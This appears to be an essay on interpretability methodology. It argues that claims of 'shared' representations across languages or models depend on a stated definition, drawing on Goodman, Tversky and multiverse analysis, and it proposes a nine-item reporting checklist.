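The best-known argument that facts alone do not determine similarity comes from a 1970 essay by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). Goodman considers the idea that two things are more similar the more properties they have in common. If every class of objects counts as a property, this idea makes all pairs equally similar, because any two of n objects have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties in common. For example, if the objects are the subject, the verb and the last token, the subject and the verb have two properties in common, since both belong to the class of those two positions and to the class of all three. Every other pair also has two.

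This argument's weak point is that few people would count every arbitrary class as a property. Goodman therefore considers counting only important properties, or weighting properties by importance, but objects that importance depends on context and interests. At an airport, a passer-by may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination.

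His other example is closer to the difference between comparing activations and patching them. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. Similarly, the distance between two activations does not determine whether they have the same effect on the output.

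Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. But he argues that adding a frame of reference completes the statement that something moves, whereas naming the property that two things have in common makes the word "similar" superfluous. He writes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". An author who reports that position Q has a mean canonical correlation of 0.90 between English and French adds nothing by calling it shared. Quine (1969) likewise wrote of "the dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity".

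Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take Goodman's criticism seriously but think it goes too far. They suggest that someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal, the quagga, is similar to a zebra will be fairly confident that it has hooves but less sure that it has stripes. They had no data on this example, but their experiments support the broader point that comparing two things systematically helps to determine which properties count. Human judgements of similarity therefore vary with context, but not randomly. With CKA or patching, however, the researcher has to select the relevant properties in advance by choosing the formula.

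### One pair, both more similar and more different

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, put the choice of properties into a formula. He represented objects a and b by their sets of features, A and B, and wrote their similarity as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The three sets contain the features that a and b have in common, those that only a has and those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The formula gives a family of similarity scales, in which only common features count when α and β are zero, and only differences count when θ is zero.

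Comparing circuits by their common components can give the opposite ranking from comparing them by their distinct components. Suppose two circuits have 60 components in common and 30 each of their own, while another two have 20 in common and five each of their own. If each component counts once, the first pair is more similar by common components (60 against 20) but also more different by distinct ones (60 against 10).

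Tversky found the same pattern in people's judgements. He asked 30 people which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. He asked another 30 people which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the Germanys. He argued that people give more weight to common features when judging similarity than when judging difference. These people knew the Germanys better, so they knew of more features that the two countries shared and more that differed.

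A related formula divides the common features by a weighted total:

f(A ∩ B) / (f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A))

If f counts components and both weights are 1, this is IoU. If α is 1 and β is 0, it is the share of A that also appears in B, which can change when A and B are swapped. For example, if a circuit of 10 components lies entirely inside a circuit of 40, the second version gives 1 when A is the smaller circuit and 0.25 when A is the larger, whereas IoU is 0.25 both ways. The second version is better for finding out whether one circuit contains another.

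Counting features still requires judgement. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features independently of context. Latents raise the same problem, because researchers must match them before they can count any as shared.

### The argument for publishing a definition

The case for treating sharedness as a stated convention has five steps:

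1. Reasonable measures sometimes rank the same candidates in opposite orders.
2. Without a stated purpose, facts about the network do not select one of these measures.
3. Readers cannot recover the definition from the word "shared" or from a score.
4. People who seem to disagree about networks may therefore be disagreeing about words.
5. Publishing the definition separates the two disputes.

### Defective measures

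Some reversals, but not all, come from a defective measure. With too few prompts, for example, every canonical correlation is 1, even for shuffled translations. A measure that cannot distinguish matched pairs from shuffled ones cannot show whether translations correspond, so its ranking should be disregarded. Raw CKA has a milder version of this problem when chance levels differ between positions.

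Some reversals remain after defective measures are removed. CKA and the mean canonical correlation rank positions P and Q in opposite orders, even though that constructed case has unlimited prompts and no sampling error.

It is less clear how many reversals among real models would survive the same check. In the language study, for example, the CKA scores were uncalibrated. The first step requires only that some reversals be genuine, but researchers who find a reversal should rule out chance levels and noise before attributing it to different meanings of "shared".

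### The network's own purpose

A critic of the second step can argue that there is already a purpose in how the network's later layers use activations. Two activations could then count as shared when the later layers respond to them similarly, whatever the researcher wants to know. This is a good reason to use patching for questions about what a network does with an activation.

But a language model has many outputs, so someone has to decide which output matters. French and English activations might be interchangeable when the model names a city but not when it chooses between formal and informal address. Some questions also concern information that the network may not use. A researcher who wants to detect a prompt's language from a model's activations needs to know what an outside classifier can read, even from directions that have little effect on the output.

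### External criteria

A stronger objection is that researchers can use an external criterion to choose between measures. Khaous and Wisniewski argue that comparing measures with each other can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. For that, researchers need a reference that does not depend on the models, such as the acoustic arrangement of vowels. Bo and colleagues used a behavioural criterion, which favoured CKA and Procrustes. They also found that behavioural measures were generally more consistent with each other than representational measures were, which makes behaviour a fairly stable standard.

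These studies show that some measures are better than others for a particular purpose, but choosing the criterion for judging them is a way of choosing the purpose. Khaous and Wisniewski say that their acoustic reference does not determine what a speech model ought to represent. A model designed to recognise speakers might work well with a different arrangement of vowels. Behaviour is also the wrong criterion for a researcher who wants to know whether two models that give identical answers work the same way internally.

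The criterion itself can also be wrong, even when its results are repeatable. Khaous and Wisniewski split their recordings in half and compared the vowel arrangements from the two halves. The median reliability across languages was 0.997, but it would not fall if the software made the same error in both halves, such as consistently placing a resonance an octave too high.

The second step therefore holds, with a qualification. Facts about networks do not determine a purpose, but once an author has stated one, facts can show that a measure is unsuitable for it. For example, if an author's stated purpose is to predict transfer between languages and the measure fails to predict it, the author cannot defend the measure by calling it a convention.

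### What readers can work out for themselves

Work by Medin and colleagues provides a basis for objecting to the third step. People often understand what "similar" means without an explanation because they can tell from context which properties matter. Readers of a specialist paper might do the same with "shared".

Activation data can sometimes determine which features count as shared, but even simple cases leave several answers open. Suppose latents 1 and 2 are active on a sentence in English, 2 and 3 on its French translation, and 3 and 1 on its German translation. Each pair of languages has one latent in common, so every pair has a top-2 overlap of 50% and an IoU of 33%, but no latent is active in all three languages. Depending on the measure, it is accurate to report that half, a third or none of the features are shared. Goodman makes the same point about similarity in general with three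 two-coloured discs. One is red and blue, one is blue and yellow, and one is yellow and red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three.

Thresholds are equally hard to guess. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog post about biological classification, describes how numerical taxonomists hoped to classify organisms by computer without relying on theory. They still had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%. Bacteriologists may have known which threshold their colleagues used, but an outsider could not have inferred it from the resulting groups. Interpretability researchers agree even less, since they use different measures as well as different thresholds.

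### When several measures agree

If CKA, neighbour overlap and patching all rank the subject position as more shared than the verb position, an author doesn't need to choose between the measures for that comparison. Their agreement also supports the ranking better than one measure would, because the ranking doesn't depend on a single formula.

But this agreement itself amounts to a definition, under which one position is more shared than another if every measure on a list scores it higher. Readers need to know which measures are on the list, because adding one can end the agreement. The rule also leaves some pairs of positions unranked, such as P and Q, and ranking one position above another does not establish that either is shared enough to count.

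Measures can agree closely on one set of materials and poorly on another. In one of Tversky's tests, judgements of similarity between countries were almost the exact opposite of judgements of difference, with a correlation of −0.98. For two sets of drawings, Medin and colleagues found correlations of only −0.67 and −0.70. They conclude from a wider review that measures of similarity are clearly related but partly capture different things. Measures can also agree because the same mistake affects them. If a researcher pairs the wrong translations, CKA and neighbour overlap can both be low, and their agreement does not make the result more valid.

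### Disputes about words and disputes about networks

Goodman's idea of a blank suggests a test for the fourth step. Each side rewrites its claim without the word "shared". If the new claims can both be true together, the disagreement was at least partly about words.

The dispute over sparse autoencoders largely disappears under this test, because a 30% match by a cosine rule is compatible with high similarity among selected pairs of latents. The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is statistical, so agreeing on a definition would not settle it. Even after both sides specify CKA, they disagree about how to correct for the search over layers, and therefore about whether similarity increases with capability.

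People usually argue about whether a position is "shared" because they expect something to follow from the answer, such as whether a correction made in English will also work in French. In that case, their factual disagreement is about whether the correction will work. Rewriting both claims makes this clear, and the two sides can then test the correction directly instead of comparing more similarity scores.

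### Defining success

The most serious objection to the fifth step is that authors could choose a definition that guarantees the result they want. An author could count a position as shared if its CKA is above zero, publish the rule and report that every position qualifies. Publishing the rule does not prevent this, but it lets readers see that unrelated activations would also have qualified.

An author may define a word narrowly and then draw a broad conclusion from it. For example, she might count a latent as shared if two models activate it on the same tokens, under a training method that forces them to do so. She could correctly report that most latents are shared, but she could not conclude from this that the models had independently learned the same concepts, because her definition does not require independent learning. Readers can find this gap only if they have the definition and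 compare it with the conclusion.

Even an honest definition can replace the question it was meant to help answer. Goodman observes that laboratory measurements of how similar colours or sounds seem not only record ordinary judgements but also create a standard that then influences them. A popular benchmark for sharedness could likewise lead researchers to treat a high score as what "shared" means. Restating the definition's purpose alongside the score makes this easier to notice.

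### Choosing the inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski would add that choosing what to compare is a larger problem than choosing a measure. As a warning, they cite brain imaging, where almost every one of 241 surveyed studies used its own combination of analysis steps. When 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data, they chose 70 different workflows and reported different results.

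This is an objection to conventions that name only a measure, and a reason to include the inputs in the definition, because what counts as the same input depends on the research question. Goodman similarly argues that whether two experiments are repetitions of each other depends on the hypothesis they test. For example, a French translation of "Where are you?" has to use either the informal *tu* or the formal *vous*. A researcher studying how a model represents location can treat either translation as equivalent to the English, but a researcher studying politeness can't.

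### Changing a definition after an unfavourable result

The hardest case for this view is an author who changes her definition after a result contradicts her prediction. Suppose she predicts that English and French share position Q, and publishes a definition of "shared" that requires a linear CKA of at least 0.5. Q scores 0.001. She then redefines "shared" in terms of mean canonical correlation, on which Q scores 0.90. Every calculation is correct, so we cannot tell from the scores whether she improved her definition or only changed it to save her prediction.

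The change could be a legitimate refinement. She may have wanted from the start to know how many separate properties of a prompt carry over to French, and may have overlooked how heavily CKA weights the direction with the most variance. That reason would hold whatever Q had scored, and it applies to every position, including those that had supported her. P passed the old test at 0.999 and now fails at 0.10, so she has to withdraw the claim that P is shared. If she counts P as shared under the old definition and Q as shared under the new one, she is choosing definitions by their results.

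A refinement should also make new predictions that could prove her wrong. If nine of the ten directions at Q really match, classifiers trained to read them in English should work in French for nine directions at Q and only one at P. She can test this on new prompts. The original prompts cannot independently support the new definition, because she knew or could easily have guessed its result on them when she chose it.

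Trying several definitions makes a false success more likely, even if the author is honest. If unrelated activations have a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, they have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Similarity measures are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. An author can estimate the actual chance by shuffling the translations in her data many times, applying every definition she tried to each shuffle, and counting how often at least one is satisfied. This estimate works only if she includes the definitions she tried and abandoned.

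The first result also has to remain on the record, because her prediction failed under the definition she published and no later definition changes that. Giving the new claim a new name helps to keep it separate from the old one. Gröger and colleagues did this with the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, so readers can accept it without assuming that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis passed the same test.

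Sometimes an author finds no independent reason to prefer either version. Khaous and Wisniewski discovered that they had used the mean to summarise a model's activations for each vowel but the median to summarise the vowel's acoustic measurements. Because the spectral data contained more extreme values, they predicted that using medians for both would narrow the lead of speech models over simple spectral measurements, but it widened. They concluded that neither procedure was better justified, and published both results along with the failed prediction.

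## What a published definition has to state

Critics can dispute a claim of sharedness only if they can recompute it, and they need more than the measure's name to do so. For example, the released code for Interlingual Local Overlap works on one averaged vector per sentence, but Holmström and colleagues applied the measure to single tokens. They report this and their other settings, so readers can tell which version produced their scores.

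### Nine items

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The items, and the models, languages or tasks they come from | "Shared" can describe a layer, a position or a single latent |
| The inputs and how they pair up | Other sentences give other scores, and wrong pairs can hide a real match |
| Centring, exclusions and other preprocessing | Removing an offset or a few tokens can reorder the candidates |
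| The measure and all its parameters | The variance kept, k or the output score can each reverse a ranking |
| The layers, and how the author chose or combined them | The best of many layer pairs scores high partly by chance |
| The chance level, and the baseline behind it | A score of 0.5 may be far above chance or equal to it |
| The threshold | It decides which scores count as "shared" |
| The purpose | Without one, nobody can show that the measure is unsuitable |
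| The result that would count against the claim | Otherwise the author can present any outcome as support |

Recomputing a score also requires the exact version of the model. Khaous and Wisniewski downloaded eleven models for their vowel study. For six of them, they later found two versions on the machine that had produced the activations and no record of which one they had used. Numerical precision can matter too. When they recalculated their distances in double precision, one model's score for one language and layer rose from 0.794 to 0.891. They had to repeat the calculation to learn that no score at the layers they reported changed by more than 0.0066.

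### A sample definition

The following invented definition covers all nine items for the claim "this latent is shared between French and English in model M".

> Latent 812 of the SAE on layer 12 of model M is shared between English and French if it responds to the same sentences in both. We test this on 1,000 English news sentences with professional French translations. A sentence's score is the latent's highest activation on any token after the first, without centring. For the latent to count as shared, (a) its English and French scores must have a correlation of at least 0.6, and (b) at least 25 of the 50 top-scoring English sentences must have translations among the 50 top-scoring French ones. Both results must also be higher than in 95% of 1,000 random re-pairings of the English and French sentences. The latent and layer were chosen using other sentences. The definition is meant to predict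 whether a topic detector built on this latent in English will work in French. Failing (a) or (b) refutes the claim. If the latent passes but the detector misses more than a fifth of the French sentences whose English versions it flags, the definition is unsuitable for this purpose.

The definition does not specify how to choose the top 50 sentences when the latent is active on fewer than 50. If it is active on only 30 of 1,000 sentences, the other 970 tie at zero, and the last 20 places depend on how the software orders equal values. The definition should also require the latent to be active on at least 50 sentences in each language.

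The definition includes its last sentence because both tests ignore scale. Suppose every French score is a third of the English one. The latent would pass both tests, with a correlation of 1 and matching top-50 lists. But the definition would still fail its purpose, because a detector that flags any sentence scoring above 6 would miss every French sentence whose English version scored between 6 and 18.

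### Changing one clause at a time

Suppose latent 812 responds to the English word "bank" and the French word "banque" and meets the definition above. Each row of the next table changes only one clause of that definition. The results are invented.

| Change | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | correlation 0.66, 31 of 50 top sentences match | shared |
| k falls from 50 to 10, with half still required | 3 of 10 match | not shared |
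| Required correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.66 | not shared |
| Travel writing replaces news | correlation 0.38, 19 of 50 match | not shared |
| Patching replaces correlation | the swap removes two thirds of the latent's effect | not shared |

With k = 10, the latent fails because its strongest English sentences are about central banks and its strongest French ones are about high-street banks. A list of 50 can include both. But raising k also makes the test easier to pass by chance. For a latent active on most sentences, k = 500 would give 250 chance matches on average, enough to meet a requirement of half. Only the comparison with random re-pairings would then exclude unrelated data.

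Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 changes whether a latent counts as shared only if its correlation is between those values. An author who expects many such latents should report the correlations themselves.

Both results are lower on travel writing because the English word "bank" can also mean the side of a river, which in French is "rive", and news stories rarely mention river banks. The latent is shared on news but not on travel writing, so the claim needs to name the kind of text.

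Correlation measures whether the latent responds to the same sentences in both languages, while patching tests whether the rest of the model can use its French value in place of its English one. The test copies the French value into the English run and compares the change in output with the change from setting the latent to zero. If French values are about a third of the English ones and the output responds in proportion, the swap removes two thirds of the latent's effect. Conversely, patching can count a latent as shared when correlation does not. If later layers respond only to whether the latent is active, its French and English values may be fully interchangeable even if they are poorly correlated.

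### Seventy teams and one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter in brain imaging when each team makes its own. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, they gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods and answering yes or no to each.

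For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams answered yes. For three others, 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%.

The teams' results were more alike before they were reduced to yes-or-no answers. Each team produced a map of how strongly each point in the brain responded. In the largest group of similar maps, the average correlation between teams was between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Once each team had applied its threshold, the overlap between the active regions of two maps was typically between 0.00 and 0.06. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of brain-imaging practice, points out that requiring yes-or-no answers was a source of the disagreement. It was not the only source, because the answers still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied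 a single threshold and a single definition of each region to all the maps.

The study also gives a reason to report the properties that settings produce, as well as the settings themselves. Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes, but the amount of smoothing a team deliberately applied did not significantly predict its answers. Other steps, such as the correction for head movement, apparently also affected smoothness. A reader who knew only the smoothing setting would not have known how smooth the map was, which was the property associated with the answers. The same problem could occur with SVCCA if a paper reports a 99% cut-off but not the number of directions kept.

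Readers are also poor at guessing how a different analysis would have turned out. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a market in which researchers from outside the teams bet on the teams' results. The market prices implied that, on average, 69% of teams would answer yes, but fewer than a third did.

This sensitivity also appears in survey research. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Agreement was low again, whatever the teams' expertise. Neither project involved neural networks, so the size of the effect may be different in interpretability. The vowel study is closer evidence because its rankings of languages changed with the method of calculating distances.

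### Reporting several definitions at once

When several definitions suit the stated purpose, an author can report the result under each of them. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced this approach for choices in data processing. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each step and repeats the analysis for every consistent combination.

Steegen and colleagues reanalyzed two published studies of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on whether they are single. The first study had reported a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues found five steps in its data processing with more than one reasonable option, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Only seven of the 120 combinations of these options gave a significant result. In the second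 study, 88 of 210 did.

A multiverse analysis can also show which choice a result depends on. Some women had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was almost always significant when Steegen and colleagues counted these women as single, and almost never significant when they counted them as in a relationship. They suggest asking a clearer question in the next study, which would remove the need to choose.

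The sharedness results to compare are often rankings. In this invented example, an author accepts two measures and two sets of prompts. Each cell gives the higher-ranked position, followed by the two scores.

| Definition | Subject or verb | Subject or last token | Verb or last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated CKA, news | subject (0.62, 0.35) | subject (0.62, 0.41) | last token (0.41, 0.35) |
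| Calibrated CKA, dialogue | subject (0.58, 0.37) | subject (0.58, 0.30) | verb (0.37, 0.30) |
| Neighbour overlap, news | subject (0.44, 0.21) | subject (0.44, 0.28) | last token (0.28, 0.21) |
| Neighbour overlap, dialogue | subject (0.47, 0.33) | subject (0.47, 0.25) | verb (0.33, 0.25) |
| Same order under all four? | yes | yes | no |

The author does not need to choose a definition to report that the subject is the most shared position. Whether the verb or the last token ranks higher depends on the prompts, not the measure, so arguing about CKA would not settle it. If she is studying only news, she can drop the dialogue prompts, and the last token then ranks above the verb.

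*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a statistical test of all the analyses together. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and hurricanes with female names, and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

Definitions that use the same data tend to succeed or fail together, so if 18 of 20 count the subject as shared, those are not 18 independent confirmations. A joint test accounts for this. The author could shuffle the translations 1,000 times and apply all 20 definitions to each shuffle. If 18 or more count the subject as shared in only three shuffles, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.004, by the formula that Gröger and colleagues use for a single measure.

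### Defending the list of definitions

Whether a result holds under every definition on a list depends on which definitions the list includes. An author who leaves out neighbour overlap may remove the only measure that gives a different result. A critic can add one bad definition so that a ranking supported by all the good ones no longer holds across the list. Near-duplicates also distort the count. If nine of ten definitions are versions of CKA, their agreement is little evidence about other measures.

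Simonsohn and colleagues therefore admit only analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, adds that they must all test the same research question. By that rule, correlation and patching do not belong on the same list of analyses for latent 812, because they test different questions about it. If their results differ, the author has learned two things about the latent, and neither result makes the other less robust.

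Steegen and colleagues accept that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, press the point by asking what makes a choice arbitrary in the first place. Del Giudice and Gangestad separate decisions between options that are equivalent in principle, decisions between options that are not, and decisions where nobody knows. The same division works for sharedness:

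- Two random samples of 1,000 sentences from one news archive are equivalent, so a ranking that changes between them is unstable.
- Raw and calibrated CKA are not equivalent when 300 prompts meet a layer of 4,096 neurons, because chance alone can produce a very high raw score. The raw version should not be on the list.
- The choice between k = 10 and k = 50 is uncertain if the purpose does not settle how fine the distinctions between sentences should be. Del Giudice and Gangestad would treat an analysis of both as exploratory.

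*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) notes that a multiverse analysis assumes that every analysis in it is correct, but real lists can include incorrect ones. In the 70-team study, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses ran opposite to the main group's, and at least four of those teams had confused the response to possible gains with the response to the task in general in their models. Counting those maps as reasonable alternatives would make the brain data look more ambiguous than they are. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, covers how to judge whether analyses are defensible and whether they are equivalent.

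### What preregistration caught

Preregistration means recording predictions and methods before seeing the results. This makes it harder to choose a definition because of its result, but it does not show what other reasonable definitions would have given. Steegen and colleagues therefore say that preregistration cannot replace a multiverse analysis, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues agree that it would not have prevented the variation between their teams. An author can combine preregistration with a multiverse analysis by registering the whole list of definitions in advance.

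Khaous and Wisniewski report in unusual detail how their preregistered predictions about representational similarity turned out. Of the ten predictions, five failed, four held only in part and one went untested. For example, they expected discarding short vowels to affect comparisons between models most in Russian, which lost the most data, but Russian came fourth of 15 languages. They also hoped to predict the filter's effect from the mix of vowels it removed, without rerunning the analysis, but the correlation between the two across languages was only 0.118.

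Their written protocol also prevented a false finding. An early analysis that treated each vowel recording separately, without averaging over categories, gave a correlation of about −0.9 between the number of categories in a random sample and how much results varied between samples. This was an artefact because both quantities changed with the number of recordings in the sample. A test they had specified three days earlier, which kept the number of recordings fixed, showed no correlation.

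Late in the project, they noticed that their group of "self-supervised" models included two trained on transcriptions. They could have justified redefining the group, but they had registered its members and already seen the results, so they left it unchanged and reported how much the two models affected the results.

Preregistration did not catch other errors, including a data-averaging mistake that made an effect in one language look four times its true size. For six weeks, that effect was the main motivation for the paper. Outsiders also cannot check two of the ten predictions, because there is no public record of them. Authors who want credit for a prediction need to deposit it somewhere that records the date.

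### Proposals from 2026

Several papers from 2026 recommend parts of such a definition. In a closing checklist, Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category compared, stating and varying the rule for including data, and comparing models at the same relative depth. The checklist has no entry for the purpose of a comparison or for a threshold. Gröger and colleagues supply the chance level, including the correction for searching over layers. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing two checks alongside Interlingual Local Overlap: the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity of random pairs of activations. Readers could use these checks to see when a few directions may dominate the scores.

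Gröger and colleagues recommend a calibration that works with many similarity measures, whereas Holmström and colleagues recommend one measure as the main one for sharing between languages, based on evidence from only five model families.

### What it costs

The sample definition takes about 150 words, which most papers have room for. Defending a list of alternatives takes much more space. In the supplement to *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn and colleagues devote nine pages to the reasonable analyses for the hurricane study alone. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because three options at each of six steps make 729 combinations. Recomputing CKA 729 times from stored activations is usually quick, but patching requires new runs of the model each time. Short and colleagues say researchers can compute a sample of the plausible analyses instead of all of them.

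Standardising on one measure too early could do more harm than long papers. CKA did so well on convolutional networks in 2019 that a conference could reasonably have made it compulsory, but it later failed to predict transfer between languages. Requiring authors to name and justify their measure is safer than prescribing one. The list of required items should also stay open, because Khaous and Wisniewski added several entries to their checklist only after making the mistakes those entries would have prevented.

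Authors can also fill in every item without justifying their choices. "Purpose: to measure cross-lingual similarity" suits almost any measure, and "threshold: 0.7, as in earlier work" gives no reason for 0.7. Khaous and Wisniewski had a similar problem with a software test suite, which reported success because it had found no tests to run. Reviewers can ask whether the stated purpose rules out at least one measure, and what would go wrong if the threshold were lower. For latent 812, the author could answer the second question by testing the detector on latents with correlations just below 0.6. If it worked equally well in French for those, she would have no reason to keep the threshold at 0.6.
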